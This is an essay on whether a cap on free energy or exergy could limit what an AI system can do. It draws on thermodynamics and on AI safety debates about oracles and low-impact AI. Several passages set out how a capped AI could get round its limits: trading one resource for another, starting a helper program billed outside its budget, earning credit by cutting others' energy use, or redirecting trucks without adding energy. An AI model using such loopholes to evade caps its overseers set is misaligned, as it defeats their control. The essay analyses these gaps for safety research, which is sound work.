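# Free energy as a universal limit on what an AI system can use

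## Why usable energy looks like a limit that cannot be traded around

A resource cap is a fixed limit on how much of a resource an artificial intelligence (AI) system may hold or use. The resource may be money, computing time, memory, electricity or anything else the system needs. Operators set caps to control costs. People who work on AI safety want caps because a system with very few resources should be able to do very little harm, even if its goals turn out to be wrong.

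Resources convert into one another, so a system can often get around a cap on one by using another. A cap is conversion-proof if no such exchange gets around it. The main candidate is a cap on free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work at a given surrounding temperature. Every physical action uses up some free energy, and no process creates it from nothing.

### What a cap is for

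Today's limits on what an AI system can use are mostly accounting rules. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps and calls on other software. *Agent Contracts* (2026) treats each of an agent's jobs as a contract with seven parts, one of which sets a budget for tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), calls to outside services and time. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) adds money and risk, defined as the probability of an unrecoverable error, and notes that any language for writing budgets must let people combine and rank these different limits. Training a model to use resources sparingly does not replace the limit. The agents in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) learned to adapt to whatever budget remained, one type of resource at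 a time, but a strict budget still needed an external cutoff.

The safety case for caps begins with the fact that a modest goal does not by itself limit the resources a system uses, whereas a cap does. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can spend more resources checking and rechecking its count. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the AI keeps checking, and keeps acquiring the resources to do so, as long as nothing else it could do has a higher expected value.

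Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the claim that systems with many different goals would seek power and resources. A cap that is easy to impose is worth having on either view, because it guards against power seeking even if that is unlikely.

### How a capped system can trade its way out

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it would benefit from money to buy chess books and lessons. Suppose the robot's owner caps its money at $100. The robot could then analyse games for a chess club in exchange for computing time on the club's machines. It would stay within the cap but gain thousands of hours to play training games against itself, which may improve its chess as much as the lessons would have. If the owner also caps computing time,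 the robot can ask for memory or a club member's help instead.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model that covers such exchanges. At each step, an agent holds a set of resources and allocates them to different regions of the world. What it can do in a region depends on what it has allocated there, and each action may use up some resources and return others. Technology also counts as a resource, one that unlocks new actions, each of which exchanges one set of resources for another. Extra resources only widen the agent's choices, so acquiring them never leaves it worse off if it gets back at least the resources it spent to do so. In a model like this, a cap on one resource rules out some strategies but leaves open every conversion that ends in a different resource. The model assumes that the agent finds the best strategy outright,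 which no real system does, so it is a much better guide to which exchanges exist than to which ones a real system would discover.

Milder versions appear in tests of current agents. *BAGEN* (2026) separates an agent's internal budget, the tokens it uses for reasoning, from its external budget, the resources it uses in its environment. The external resources depend on one another. Holding more stock brings in revenue but fills the warehouse, and borrowing eases a cash shortage today but requires repayments later.

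One response is to cap every resource at once. In *safe questions to ask an oracle*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum about AI systems that only answer questions ("oracles"), one participant drew up test questions with a threshold for each resource: a millisecond, a watt, a cubic foot of space, 10²⁷ atoms, a billion operations. Such a list protects only against the exchanges its writer thought of, and a capable system may find others. It would therefore be better to cap a single resource that all the others depend on.

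### Energy, entropy and free energy

Systems move energy and change its form but never use it up, so energy is an odd thing to cap. It is also a poor guide to what a system can do. The air in a bedroom holds around 3.5 kilowatt-hours of thermal energy, more than enough to run a laptop for a day, but nobody can use that energy to run anything while the air is the same temperature as its surroundings.

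Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, explain the difference between total and usable energy with molecules in a box. If all the molecules move to the left, their motion can drive a turbine. If they have the same energy but move randomly, only part of it can become work, because nobody knows where each molecule is or which way it is heading.

Entropy measures that disorder. It is roughly the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same from outside. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a closed system never decreases. *Information and Self-Organization II* gives everyday evidence for this law. Heat flows from a warm body to a cold one until the two reach the same temperature, and nobody observes the reverse.

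Free energy combines the two quantities:

F = U − TS

U is the system's internal energy, T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and S is the system's entropy. When the system passes from one state to another at that temperature, the most work anyone can get out of it is the drop in F. Only the drop matters, because the zero point of F is arbitrary.

Take one mole of gas, about 25 litres of it, in a cylinder at 300 kelvins, which is roughly room temperature. Let the gas slowly push out a piston until it fills twice the volume. It does about 1,730 joules of work. Its internal energy has not changed, because heat from the room has flowed in to replace what the piston took. Its entropy has gone up by about 5.8 joules per kelvin, and 300 times that increase is the 1,730 joules by which F has fallen. Now let the same gas rush into an empty second cylinder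 instead. It ends in the same state, with the same loss of free energy, and it has done no work at all. The energy is all still there, but the chance to use it has gone. That is the sense in which a system can spend free energy even though it cannot spend energy. (Engineers often prefer a close relative, exergy, which also takes in the pressure and chemistry of the surroundings.)

The term "free energy" is also used in neuroscience, where Karl Friston's free energy principle describes brains and other living systems as minimizing "variational free energy". *Making the Thermodynamic Cost of Active Inference Explicit* (Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith, 2024) distinguishes this from thermodynamic free energy. Variational free energy is a statistical quantity, an upper bound on how surprising a system's inputs are given its model of the world. Thermodynamic free energy enters the system as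 fuel and leaves it as waste heat. Gottwald and Braun trace the shared name to the similarity between the two formulas. The limit discussed here applies only to thermodynamic free energy.

### From a list of resources to a budget of 100 kilowatt-hours

Free energy entered the AI safety literature as something that AI systems would try to get. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them, and that acquiring resources is one. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) named the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, reasoning that more of them helps with almost any goal. Bostrom later gave nearly the same list: "time, space, and matter, and other forms of free energy". Physicists who study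 computers give a similar list. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) count time, energy, entropy and free energy as the physical resources that computation requires.

Free energy is the only item on Omohundro's list that work uses up for good, which is why it looks like the natural thing to cap. A system can vacate space it has occupied and melt down matter to use it again, and time passes whether or not the system does anything.

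The proposal to ration energy came later, in *safe questions to ask an oracle*. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, had asked the forum's members which questions would be safe to put to an oracle. One worry was that the system might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to answer. A participant suggested putting the limit in the question itself: "Consuming no more than 100 kWh of energy (gross, total), answer the following question". The participant could not think of any really dangerous attack that this wording allowed, but expected to have missed some. Others soon objected that nobody had settled what counts as consumed.

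A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the energy a one-kilowatt appliance uses in an hour, so 100 kWh is 100 × 1,000 watts × 3,600 seconds, or 3.6 × 10⁸ joules. A one-kilowatt electric heater would use that much in about four days, while a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, would take about 208 days. How much computation the proposal allows therefore depends on how efficiently the system computes. The proposal refers to energy rather than free energy, but for electricity the difference hardly matters, since almost all electrical energy can do work.

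### The argument, and the two claims inside it

The case for such a budget runs as follows.

1. Every action an AI system takes, computing included, spends free energy.
2. No process yields more free energy than it takes in.
3. So no exchange of money, computing time, matter or anything else can stretch a fixed supply of free energy.
4. So a limit on free energy limits everything else the system can do.

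The first premise needs a small qualification, because perfectly reversible computation would in principle use no free energy until the system acts on its surroundings. Fields and colleagues attribute all of the free energy used in such a process to that last step. An oracle has to act on its surroundings to answer questions, so the premise still holds, although the minimum free energy required may be tiny.

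A larger difficulty is that the list conflates two claims, (a) that no conversion creates more free energy and (b) that a limit on free energy limits effects. The second premise is a form of (a), and the conclusion is a form of (b).

The strongest support for (a) comes from quantum physics. Brandão, Horodecki and colleagues (2011), in *The Resource Theory of Quantum States Out of Thermal Equilibrium*, asked what an experimenter could make out of what, given unlimited surroundings at one fixed temperature and complete control over every operation that conserves energy. Anything already in balance with the surroundings is free for the taking and no use for work. Anything out of balance is a resource. They proved that in large quantities every such resource converts into every other, and that the best possible rate is

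R(A → B) = (F(A) − F₀) / (F(B) − F₀)

where F₀ is the free energy the same system would have in balance with its surroundings. Suppose A stands six units above that level and B stands two units above it. One A then makes three Bs. If some cleverer process made four, the experimenter could turn three of them back into an A, keep the fourth, and repeat this for ever. The reasoning goes back to the nineteenth-century engineer Sadi Carnot, and *The role of quantum information in thermodynamics* (2015) draws the same consequence: better rates would allow a perpetual motion engine. Free energy thus behaves like a currency with exchange rates that nobody can beat. In *The resource theory under conditioned thermal operations* (2016) the comparison is nearly literal, with one "standard resource" through which all the other conversions can pass.

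This result suits a cap for two reasons. First, Brandão and colleagues gave their experimenter far more control than any engineer has, so greater intelligence or better technology does not loosen the limit. Second, the limit also applies to small systems, although the exact rate holds only for large quantities. *The role of quantum information in thermodynamics* describes a family of quantities, including free energy, that can never increase in a single conversion, so a small system faces extra restrictions on top of the usual one.

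The proof requires a complete account of every source and sink of energy, and an AI system in the world has sources all around it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make but later return it. A square metre of panel in a sunny place delivers very roughly one kilowatt-hour a day. A system that used part of its 100 kWh to get one built would have another 100 kWh in a little over three months. It could get more energy faster by buying electricity from the grid. In both cases the system gains access to a second supply of free energy without creating any. Physics therefore supports (a) for a system cut off from other sources. For any other system, the cap has to count all the free energy the system uses, from every source, which is probably what "gross, total" was meant to specify.

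Physics gives much less support to claim (b). It does support a weak version, that a system with 100 kWh and no other source of energy can do at most 100 kWh of work, which is enough to lift a thousand tonnes about 37 metres. But most of the harms that people fear from an AI system do not involve lifting heavy loads, and no law of thermodynamics fixes how much harm a joule can do. The same amount of energy can serve a harmless purpose or a very harmful one. Improvements in efficiency also weaken the cap. Omohundro expects advanced systems to work at getting more out of every joule, so a budget that is tight this year may be loose the next.

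So (b) is the claim that needs testing, and the test cannot start until the cap names an exact physical quantity.

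## Choosing the physical quantity to limit

Suppose the oracle draws 100 kWh from the wall, answers its question and stops. All 100 kWh still exist as heat, most of it in the room, so strictly speaking the machine has consumed no energy. *The Characteristics of the Exergy Reference Environment and Its Implications* (Gaudreau, Fraser and Murphy, 2012) points out that counting matter has the same problem, because ordinary processes conserve matter too.

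### Energy and the two free energies

The original proposal closes that loophole by limiting gross energy, which counts all the energy the system takes in and subtracts nothing for what it puts out. Gross energy is also easy to measure. DiMurro (2026), in *Quantity and Quality*, calls reporting energy in joules or kilowatt-hours "simple and universally adopted".

Energy stops being a good measure of the work a system can do once the system can get energy in forms other than electricity. A kilowatt-hour of heat in lukewarm water counts as much toward an energy limit as a kilowatt-hour of electricity, though it can do hardly any work. That error is at least safe, because it overstates what the system can do. Compressed air is a worse case, because an inventory of energy understates the work it can deliver. A cubic metre of air at 100 atmospheres and room temperature can deliver about 10 kWh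 of work, yet it contains almost exactly as much energy as the same air let out into the room. The work comes from heat that the air draws in from the room as it expands.

Free energy does reflect the difference. F, the Helmholtz free energy, correctly gives the available work when the temperature stays fixed and nothing has to push the atmosphere aside. The gas in the cylinder could deliver 1,730 joules by doubling its volume only because it expanded into a vacuum. It started at about atmospheric pressure, so in an ordinary room the piston would not have moved. Pushing back the outside air would have taken about 2,500 joules, more than the gas could deliver.

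Chemists deal with this by using the Gibbs free energy, G = U + pV − TS, where p is the pressure and V the volume. The drop in G is the most work, beyond that of pushing back the air, that a process can deliver if it starts and ends at the temperature and pressure of its surroundings. Many batteries and fuel cells come close to meeting that condition, but steam and compressed air do not. A limit on anything an AI system might obtain therefore needs a more general quantity.

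### Exergy

Exergy is the most work obtainable from something as it comes into balance with a stated environment. Zanchini (2023), in *A unified deduction of the expressions of exergy and flow exergy*, derives the full formula:

X = U + p₀V − T₀S − Σ μᵢ₀nᵢ

U, V and S are the internal energy, volume and entropy of the thing whose exergy we want. A subscript 0 marks a property of the surroundings.

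- p₀V is the work the atmosphere does in closing in on the space the thing used to fill.
- T₀S is the heat that has to go into the surroundings to carry the entropy away. None of it can become work.
- In the last term, nᵢ is the number of moles of substance i, and μᵢ₀ is that substance's chemical potential in the surroundings, roughly the energy that one mole brings along when it joins them. That energy stays with the matter, so the formula subtracts it.

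Kinetic and gravitational potential energy can be converted entirely into work, so they count in full toward exergy. The two free energies, F and G, are special cases of exergy. For a sealed system that starts and ends at the temperature of its surroundings, the drop in exergy equals the drop in F if the volume stays fixed, and the drop in G if the system starts and ends at the pressure of its surroundings.

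Electricity is all exergy. For heat that arrives at a steady temperature T, the fraction that can become work is 1 − T₀/T, with both temperatures in kelvins. At 60 °C, in surroundings at 20 °C, that is 1 − 293/333, or about 0.12. An exergy budget of 100 kWh therefore covers 100 kWh of electricity or about 830 kWh of such heat. (A tank of water that starts at 60 °C and cools as it gives up its heat is worth only about half as much per kilowatt-hour.)

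Zanchini's worked example, hydrogen, shows what the chemical term adds. Burning one mole of hydrogen to water vapour lowers the Gibbs free energy by 228.6 kilojoules. Separating the oxygen from ordinary air takes a little work, but the vapour could in principle yield rather more as it spreads out into air that holds much less of it. The net gain is 8.4 kilojoules, for a total of 236.9. About three kilograms of hydrogen would use up the whole 100 kWh.

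### What the reference environment decides

All these figures depend on the surroundings. If the air in Zanchini's example were saturated with moisture instead of half saturated, the hydrogen would be worth about 1.7 kilojoules less. For heat the choice matters much more, and the same kilowatt-hour can validly count for three different amounts. The European Union (2018) set the surroundings at 0 °C in the Renewable Energy Directive, to divide a plant's greenhouse gas emissions between the heat and the electricity it produces. Heat at 60 °C therefore counts as 0.18 instead of 0.12. If the heat goes to warm buildings, the plant may instead use 0.3546, the value for heat at 150 °C.

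Measuring chemical free energy requires more choices. *Towards an International Reference Environment of Chemical Exergy* (Szargut, Valero and colleagues, 2005) assigns each element a reference substance, a common and stable form that counts as fully spent. For copper it uses the ions dissolved in seawater, which gives the metal a value of 134 kilojoules per mole. It also compares copper's most abundant mineral with its most stable form and finds a difference of 1,423 kilojoules per mole, more than ten times that value.

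Ahrendts (1980) tried to avoid choosing reference substances one by one. He calculated the chemical equilibrium that the atmosphere, the oceans and a layer of the Earth's crust would reach together, and measured free energy relative to it. The results still depended on the thickness chosen for the layer, because a thick layer uses up the oxygen. According to Gaudreau, Fraser and Murphy, a crust 1,000 metres deep made oxygen valuable and fossil fuels worthless by this measure, and Ahrendts settled for one metre.

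A chemical reaction only rearranges atoms, so the reference values of the elements cancel, and burning a fuel releases the same exergy whichever table is used. The table only determines whether that exergy is attributed to the fuel or to the oxygen. But a cap would presumably count the fuel and not the air, so under the 1,000-metre table the system could burn coal with almost none of the exergy counting against the cap. The reference environment for a cap therefore has to contain ordinary air.

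Some physicists would rather do without a reference environment. Becattini (2022), in *Exergy of an open continuous medium*, counts the arbitrary reference state among the main problems with exergy and derives a balance that does not need one. Gaggioli (2012), in *The Dead State*, returns to the nineteenth-century physicist Willard Gibbs, who asked how much work a body could deliver as its own parts came into balance with each other. Gibbs's measure is cleaner physics, but a budget needs quantities that can be added, and these cannot. A hot tank at uniform temperature has no available energy in this sense, and neither does a cold one, but together they can run an engine.

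Gaudreau, Fraser and Murphy recommend choosing a separate environment for each process. An engineer can do that because they know which process is running. Someone writing a cap does not know what the system will try, so I think a single published table is better here, even though its values are arbitrary.

The amount of uranium a budget allows depends on whether exergy includes the energy from fission. By the table of Szargut and colleagues, a kilogram of uranium-235 has a chemical exergy of about 5 million joules, or 1.4 kWh. If fission counts, it has about 8 × 10¹³ joules, or 22 million kWh. So a budget of 100 kWh allows the system either 70 kilograms of uranium-235 or about 4.5 milligrams. *An exergy based assessment of the efficiency of nuclear fuel cycles* (2022) adds about 10% to the nuclear figure under earlier definitions by also counting the later decay of the fission products.

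The cap has to name the reactions that count towards it. *Quantifying global exergy resources* (Hermann, 2006) sorts exergy into physical, chemical and nuclear. If the cap counted all three for everything, a glass of water would exceed it, because fusing the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in a litre of tap water would release roughly 3,000 kWh. A sensible list would cover whatever reactions the system could plausibly set off, and would need revising as technology improved.

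### Does matter need a limit of its own?

A cap on exergy covers matter only if usable energy can substitute for matter. In *Energy Analysis and Economic Valuation* (1979), the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen denied that it can. He attacked the "energetic dogma" that only energy matters, arguing that "matter matters, too". Tyres and coins wear away, for example, and the lost material ends up scattered too thinly to use. He thought this loss might deserve the status of a fourth law of thermodynamics. *Thermodynamic Roots of Economics*, published by CASSE, a group that campaigns for an economy that does not grow, makes the related claim that the second law rules out perfect recycling.

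In *The second law, the fourth law, recycling and limits to growth*, Ayres (1999) argues that the second law does not prevent an industrial society from recycling everything, provided it has an outside source of exergy, such as the sun, and a large stockpile of inactive material. Kåberger and Månsson (2001) also reject the supposed fourth law.

The critics are right about the physics. The least work needed to gather a scattered substance grows only with the logarithm of its dilution. For gold, measured against the traces in ordinary rock, Szargut and colleagues put this work at about 60 kilojoules per mole, which is less than a tenth of a kilowatt-hour per kilogram. An ideal process could therefore collect more than a tonne of gold with 100 kWh.

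Real processes are far less efficient than this. Gaudreau, Fraser and Murphy reproduce figures compiled by the engineer Alicia Valero that compare the work people use to concentrate metals with the theoretical minimum. The ratio is 97 for iron, 2,250 for aluminium and 422,879 for gold. At gold's ratio, 100 kWh is enough to concentrate about three grams.

Georgescu-Roegen was wrong about the law, but his advice is good for anyone writing a cap. Exergy measures how much work a lump of metal could deliver, but it is a very poor measure of how much work a system saves by already having the metal. A system that receives a kilogram of refined gold would use less than a tenth of a kilowatt-hour of its cap, although making the gold would have taken tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours at the same ratio.

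The gap is even wider for machines. Silicon has a chemical exergy of 854 kilojoules per mole, about 8 kWh per kilogram, and this is practically the same in a working chip as in a crushed one. What the chip can do depends on how its parts are arranged, and the exergy of that arrangement, considered as information, is tiny. A limit on exergy therefore treats a working machine as worth no more than its scrap. It also fails to account for toxicity. Gaudreau, Fraser and Murphy cite work that found little correlation between the exergy of waste and the damage it does.

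The system still can't get more work out of matter than the matter's exergy allows, so the cap remains conversion-proof in that narrow sense. But the cap also needs a rule about equipment. The simplest is a list of the only machines and materials the system may use. For an oracle that only has to print an answer, the list could be very short.

### A stock, a total or a rate

After choosing exergy, the writer of the limit must decide whether to cap how much the system holds at any moment (a stock), how much it uses over its whole life (a total), or how fast it uses exergy (a rate). Stocks and totals are measured in joules or kilowatt-hours, and rates in watts.

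The proposal for the oracle limits the total energy it can use. Because a total runs out, a system that has gone wrong eventually stops. But a total doesn't limit bursts. A system that used its 100 kWh in one second would be running at 360 megawatts, the output of a fair-sized power station. And if every question comes with a fresh 100 kWh, the total becomes a rate that users set by how often they ask. Ten questions a day would allow an average of about 42 kilowatts.

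Limiting the rate has the opposite weakness, because it leaves the total unbounded. At 100 watts the system can never do much at once, but it uses 876 kWh in a year and can run indefinitely. If the limit applies only to the supply cable, the system can also store energy. A battery charged at 100 watts holds 100 kWh after six weeks, and the limit would not stop the system from releasing all of it in a minute.

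A limit on the stock of free energy prevents the system from saving it up, but depends more than the other limits on the reference environment, because everything in the system counts towards it. In Szargut and colleagues' table, twelve kilograms of aluminium hold about 100 kWh of exergy, so the oracle's casing could put it over the limit before it is switched on. The rule would have to exempt the structure and count only stores that the system can draw on.

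The limits work better together. If the system may store at most S and draw at most P from outside, it can use at most S + Pt in any period of length t. With a 1 kWh battery and a 100-watt supply, that comes to 3.4 kWh in a day. A 100 kWh limit on total use would then shut the system down after about six weeks of continuous use. For an oracle I would set all three, since each is easy to add once the others are in place.

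### Entropy production

The last candidate gives the word "consumed" a physical meaning. In Zanchini's derivation, the useful work that a process delivers is

W = X − T₀ × (entropy produced)

A perfect process produces no entropy and delivers all the exergy as work. Any real process produces entropy, and by the Gouy–Stodola theorem the work it loses equals that entropy times the absolute temperature of the surroundings. If the oracle turns 100 kWh of electricity (3.6 × 10⁸ J) into heat in surroundings at 20 °C (293 K), it produces about 1.2 million joules per kelvin of entropy. The rate of entropy production is how fast that total grows, which for a one-kilowatt heater at the same temperature is 3.4 watts per kelvin.

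Limiting entropy production has two advantages. Entropy production is never negative, so a system cannot offset its use by giving something back. It also depends on the actual states before and after, so nobody has to choose a reference state in which copper counts as fully spent. The temperature of the surroundings matters only when converting entropy production into lost work. Outdoors that temperature changes from hour to hour, and *The Gouy-Stodola Theorem and the derivation of exergy revised* (2020) extends the theorem used for this conversion to surroundings whose temperature and pressure vary.

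The drawback of limiting entropy production is that stored exergy doesn't count. If a system draws 100 kWh, turns 60 into heat and stores 40 in a battery, only the 60 count toward the limit. Work it delivers elsewhere, such as lifting a weight or refining a metal, doesn't count either. A system could therefore build up reserves under such a limit as long as it did so efficiently, so gross exergy intake seems to me the better main limit, with entropy production as a check on it.

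Measuring entropy production is a matter of bookkeeping, since no instrument reads it directly. One draws a boundary and works out

entropy produced = rise in entropy inside + entropy carried out − entropy carried in

Heat that crosses the boundary at temperature T carries entropy equal to its energy divided by T. Matter carries an amount of entropy that depends on its temperature, pressure and composition, and chemists have tabulated the values for common substances. Electricity carries essentially no entropy.

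For a sealed computer running steadily, most of this is unnecessary. Nothing inside changes on average, so the rate of entropy production is the electrical power divided by the temperature at which the heat leaves. A one-kilowatt machine that gives off its heat at 40 °C produces 3.2 watts per kelvin inside the box, and the heat produces another 0.2 as it cools to 20 °C in the room. A power meter and a thermometer are enough to measure this, but the result is just the electricity reading divided by a temperature, so in this case it adds nothing to a limit in kilowatt-hours.

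Entropy production is harder to measure in an open region, because someone would have to track every flow of heat, air, water and radiation across its edge, along with changes in everything stored inside. A square kilometre of ground that absorbs an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre turns 200 megawatts into heat. That is 200,000 times the output of the one-kilowatt machine, and a passing cloud changes it by far more than the machine does. One proposal for AI systems would keep a region's entropy production close to what it would have been had the system done nothing. Applying it would require estimating that baseline, including the effect of clouds, to within a small fraction of a percent.

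## Deciding whose energy counts

Suppose an AI system that arranges deliveries receives a short prompt and responds by ordering a truck to carry a load 500 km. Producing the reply takes about a quarter of a watt-hour, according to a home test with a language model that Stevens (2024) calls anecdotal. Other estimates that Stevens found range from 1 to 10 watt-hours. If the truck burns 30 litres of diesel per 100 km, it will use 150 litres, which hold about 1,500 kWh at 10 kWh a litre. Using the home test's figure, the control gain, meaning the energy released divided by the energy spent, is about six million.

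How much of a 100 kWh budget the system has used depends on the accounting boundary, the rule for which energy flows count against the system. There are three obvious candidates.

- The meter rule charges only the electricity the system draws.
- The influence rule charges all the energy whose use the system changes.
- The baseline rule charges only the difference between what happened and the baseline, which is what would have happened had the system done nothing.

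### Charging only the electricity the system draws

Under the meter rule, the truck journey counts as a quarter of a watt-hour. A prompt that orders a truck counts the same as a prompt that produces a poem of equal length. The budget covers 400,000 such truck orders, and the journeys would together burn 600 million kWh of diesel.

This rule has the advantage that an operator can apply it with a power meter. It also resembles the way companies already do their accounts. Willison, who blogs about software, describes a table from a study of the environmental impacts of Large 2, a language model made by the French company Mistral, over its whole life. The table's entry for "enabled" impacts, those that result from people using the product, is "N/A". Willison reports that two consultancies specialising in environmental audits reviewed the study, which even covers water and scarce minerals. The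 omission is probably deliberate, since filling in the entry would require knowing what every user did with every answer.

Even the meter rule leaves some choices open. Mistral's figures for a single reply exclude the users' own devices. Its breakdown also combines training the model with running it, which together account for 85.5% of the greenhouse gas emissions. A cap has to separate them, because training a large model takes millions of kilowatt-hours, far more than a budget of 100 kWh. So the cap can sensibly cover only running the system, including its cooling.

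### The objections to the 100 kWh budget

People discussing oracles ran into the limits of the meter rule almost immediately. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute started the discussion on 27 January 2012, and it drew 41 comments, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference page on question-answering systems.

One reply in *safe questions to ask an oracle* objected that a system can reorganise a lot of the world with 100 kWh, and that it could also use the energy to create a new entity, which would do the work outside the budget and bring back the answer. Under the meter rule, both objections hold. The budget covers 400,000 short replies, enough to rent servers and start a second program on them, and the second program's electricity is billed to someone else.

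The defence was that the word "total" already covered this, because it limited how much the system could reorganise. On that reading, the limit includes the energy used by the helper and by everything else the system sets in motion. This is the influence rule. The objection in the next reply was that any action, however tiny, will eventually influence the world by more than 100 kWh, and that no clear boundary separates this influence from deliberate manipulation.

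Another exchange was about the word "consumed". Energy tends to spread into the surrounding space, so how much an AI has consumed depends on where one draws the boundary. The critic who pointed this out suspected that drawing it correctly might be as hard as making an AI friendly in general. Someone asked whether this ambiguity would allow arbitrary actions, or whether an AI that did not know what consuming energy meant would do nothing. They also asked whether some measure of entropy might work better.

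The critic replied that every simple rule they knew of either left trivial loopholes or made the AI responsible for a large portion of all the energy, or entropy, in its future light cone, the region of space and time its actions could ever affect. That amount would be enormous and would have no meaningful relation to how much harm the system could do. The critic added that people had raised the idea on the forum before and nobody had found a way around the problem.

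Another objection was that checking would never end. Someone has to verify that the system stayed within its limit, but verification also uses resources, so someone has to verify that use too, and so on. One reply was that for many search methods, one can calculate an upper limit in advance, which stops the regress. This answer works well for the meter rule, where checking takes one meter on one cable, but poorly for the influence rule, because working out everything the system changed could easily take more computation than answering the original question.

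### Charging everything the system changes

The influence rule at first gives a roughly correct result for the truck. It counts at least 1,500 kWh, so the system would exceed its limit after the truck had gone 33 km. But the rule also counts changes in energy use after the truck has stopped. If the load is 20 tonnes of firewood, the customers will burn it and release about 80,000 kWh more. If the load is roof insulation, it will reduce heating for decades, and the rule counts this too because a reduction is also a change in energy use.

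An oracle that orders nothing has the same problem. If it gives a doctor the correct diagnosis and the patient lives, the patient's ordinary life will exceed the budget in 40 hours, since humanity uses about 20 terawatts, or 2.5 kilowatts per person. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia article on building AI systems that avoid large side effects, discusses the same difficulty with an AI that cures cancer, which increases the world's population and reduces hospitals' income. Nobody wants the AI to prevent those consequences, but a limit that counts them gives it a reason to try. In Arbital's example, the AI cures cancer and then keeps the annual number of deaths constant by other means.

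Exempting whatever follows from completing the task would exempt too much, according to Arbital. An AI that has to paint every car pink might use a paint made of self-replicating machines, and their spread would also follow from the task. Separating the welcome consequences from the unwelcome ones seems to require a judgement about what people value, and an energy limit was attractive because it appeared to need no such judgement.

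Weather makes the problem worse because it is chaotic, which means that tiny disturbances grow into large ones. The warm air from the computer's cooling fan will in time alter where and when storms break. An average thunderstorm releases very roughly ten million kilowatt-hours, a hundred thousand times the budget, and under the influence rule the energy of those storms counts against the system's budget whatever it answers. Arbital gives a more extreme example, in which moving a thumb sends out gravitational ripples that very slightly disturb atoms on the far side of the galaxy.

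If every action carries the maximum penalty, the penalty no longer affects which action an AI chooses. Arbital warns that this failure could stay hidden during testing. A weak system with a crude model of the world would predict few effects from its actions and would appear to choose the modest ones. A stronger system would predict that all of its actions affect everything, and the penalty would stop restraining it. A hard cap would instead forbid every action, so the operators would have to waive it to get any answer.

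### Charging the change from a baseline

The baseline rule tries to avoid this by ignoring whatever would have happened anyway. What it charges for the truck depends on what other people would have done without the system's order:

| Without the system's order | Diesel burned in that case | Charge to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sends the load | 0 kWh | 1,500 kWh |
| A supplier 400 km away sends it | 1,200 kWh | 300 kWh |
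| A clerk books the same truck | 1,500 kWh | 0 kWh |
| Two half-empty trucks make the trip | 3,000 kWh | −1,500 kWh |

The journey is the same in every row. The rows differ only in events that never took place, so no measurement taken on the truck could distinguish them.

The negative charge in the last row creates a loophole. If savings count as credit, a system can use more energy by stopping others from using theirs. Switching off ten thousand 100-watt street lamps for a ten-hour night saves 10,000 kWh, enough credit for six more trucks.

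This problem also came up on LessWrong, in a discussion of another proposal. The proposal started from an example by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. Designers might make such an AI safer by subtracting a penalty for its impact on the world, and the proposal was to base the penalty on the additional energy the AI uses. One reply joked that a penalty strong enough to prevent bad behaviour would also make the AI extinguish the stars, since they produce far more entropy than it could save in any other way.

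The obvious fix is to penalize the system for extra entropy without rewarding it for reductions. According to the reply, this requires knowing "what would happen if you did nothing". That question may have no purely objective answer, and any solution probably involves subjective choices that have to match the ones people would make.

The reply's more serious objection was that many plans add very little entropy and still rearrange the world completely. For example, a system could swap the destinations of two trucks of equal weight, one taking medicine to a hospital and the other taking furniture to a shop. If the routes are equally long, the trucks burn as much diesel as before, but the hospital gets furniture instead of medicine. Processes that produce entropy are always running, and a system can redirect them without adding to them. This objection applies to any limit based on the change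 in energy use, however accurate the baseline estimate is.

A second proposal, the one that would keep a local region's entropy production close to its baseline, sets a margin δ on the difference:

|entropy production with the system acting − entropy production without it| ≤ δ

The proposer offered this as a partial solution to Yudkowsky's "strawberry problem", which is how to get a very capable AI to make two strawberries that are identical down to the cell without doing anything strange or disruptive. The proposer conjectured that useful tasks need much less entropy production than disasters do, and argued that the margin would therefore rule out almost all the unexpected strategies that involve a lot of optimisation.

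The margin works in both directions, so turning off the street lamps would break the limit just as lighting ten thousand new ones would. The truck would also break it, at least while it stayed in the region. Using 1,500 kWh over a seven-hour drive averages about 210 kilowatts, which at 20 °C produces entropy at roughly 700 watts per kelvin, about 200 times the rate of a one-kilowatt computer. But most of a 500 km journey lies outside any region that could be called local, and enlarging the region makes the baseline harder to estimate. Even for one square kilometre of sunlit ground, a 1% error in the estimate would be two megawatts, more than the power used by nine such trucks.

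Chaos was the main objection to this proposal too, since nobody can compute exactly what would have happened. The proposer replied that the AI needs only a reasonably accurate approximation. The proposer also conceded that someone could construct pathological environments in which estimating the baseline takes an arbitrarily large amount of computation and the AI behaves arbitrarily badly, but added that one can construct such environments for any proposal for safe AI.

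The first answer is mostly right. Nobody can forecast which day it will rain next March, but average rainfall is easy to forecast, and an AI's cooling fan doesn't change it. When many random influences already act on a chaotic system, altering one of them hardly changes the probability of any outcome. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) uses the same idea. In its example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for the candidate who wins a very close election. Armstrong and Levinstein don't count this as a high impact, because many minor events could have changed the result and nobody could have predicted the effect.

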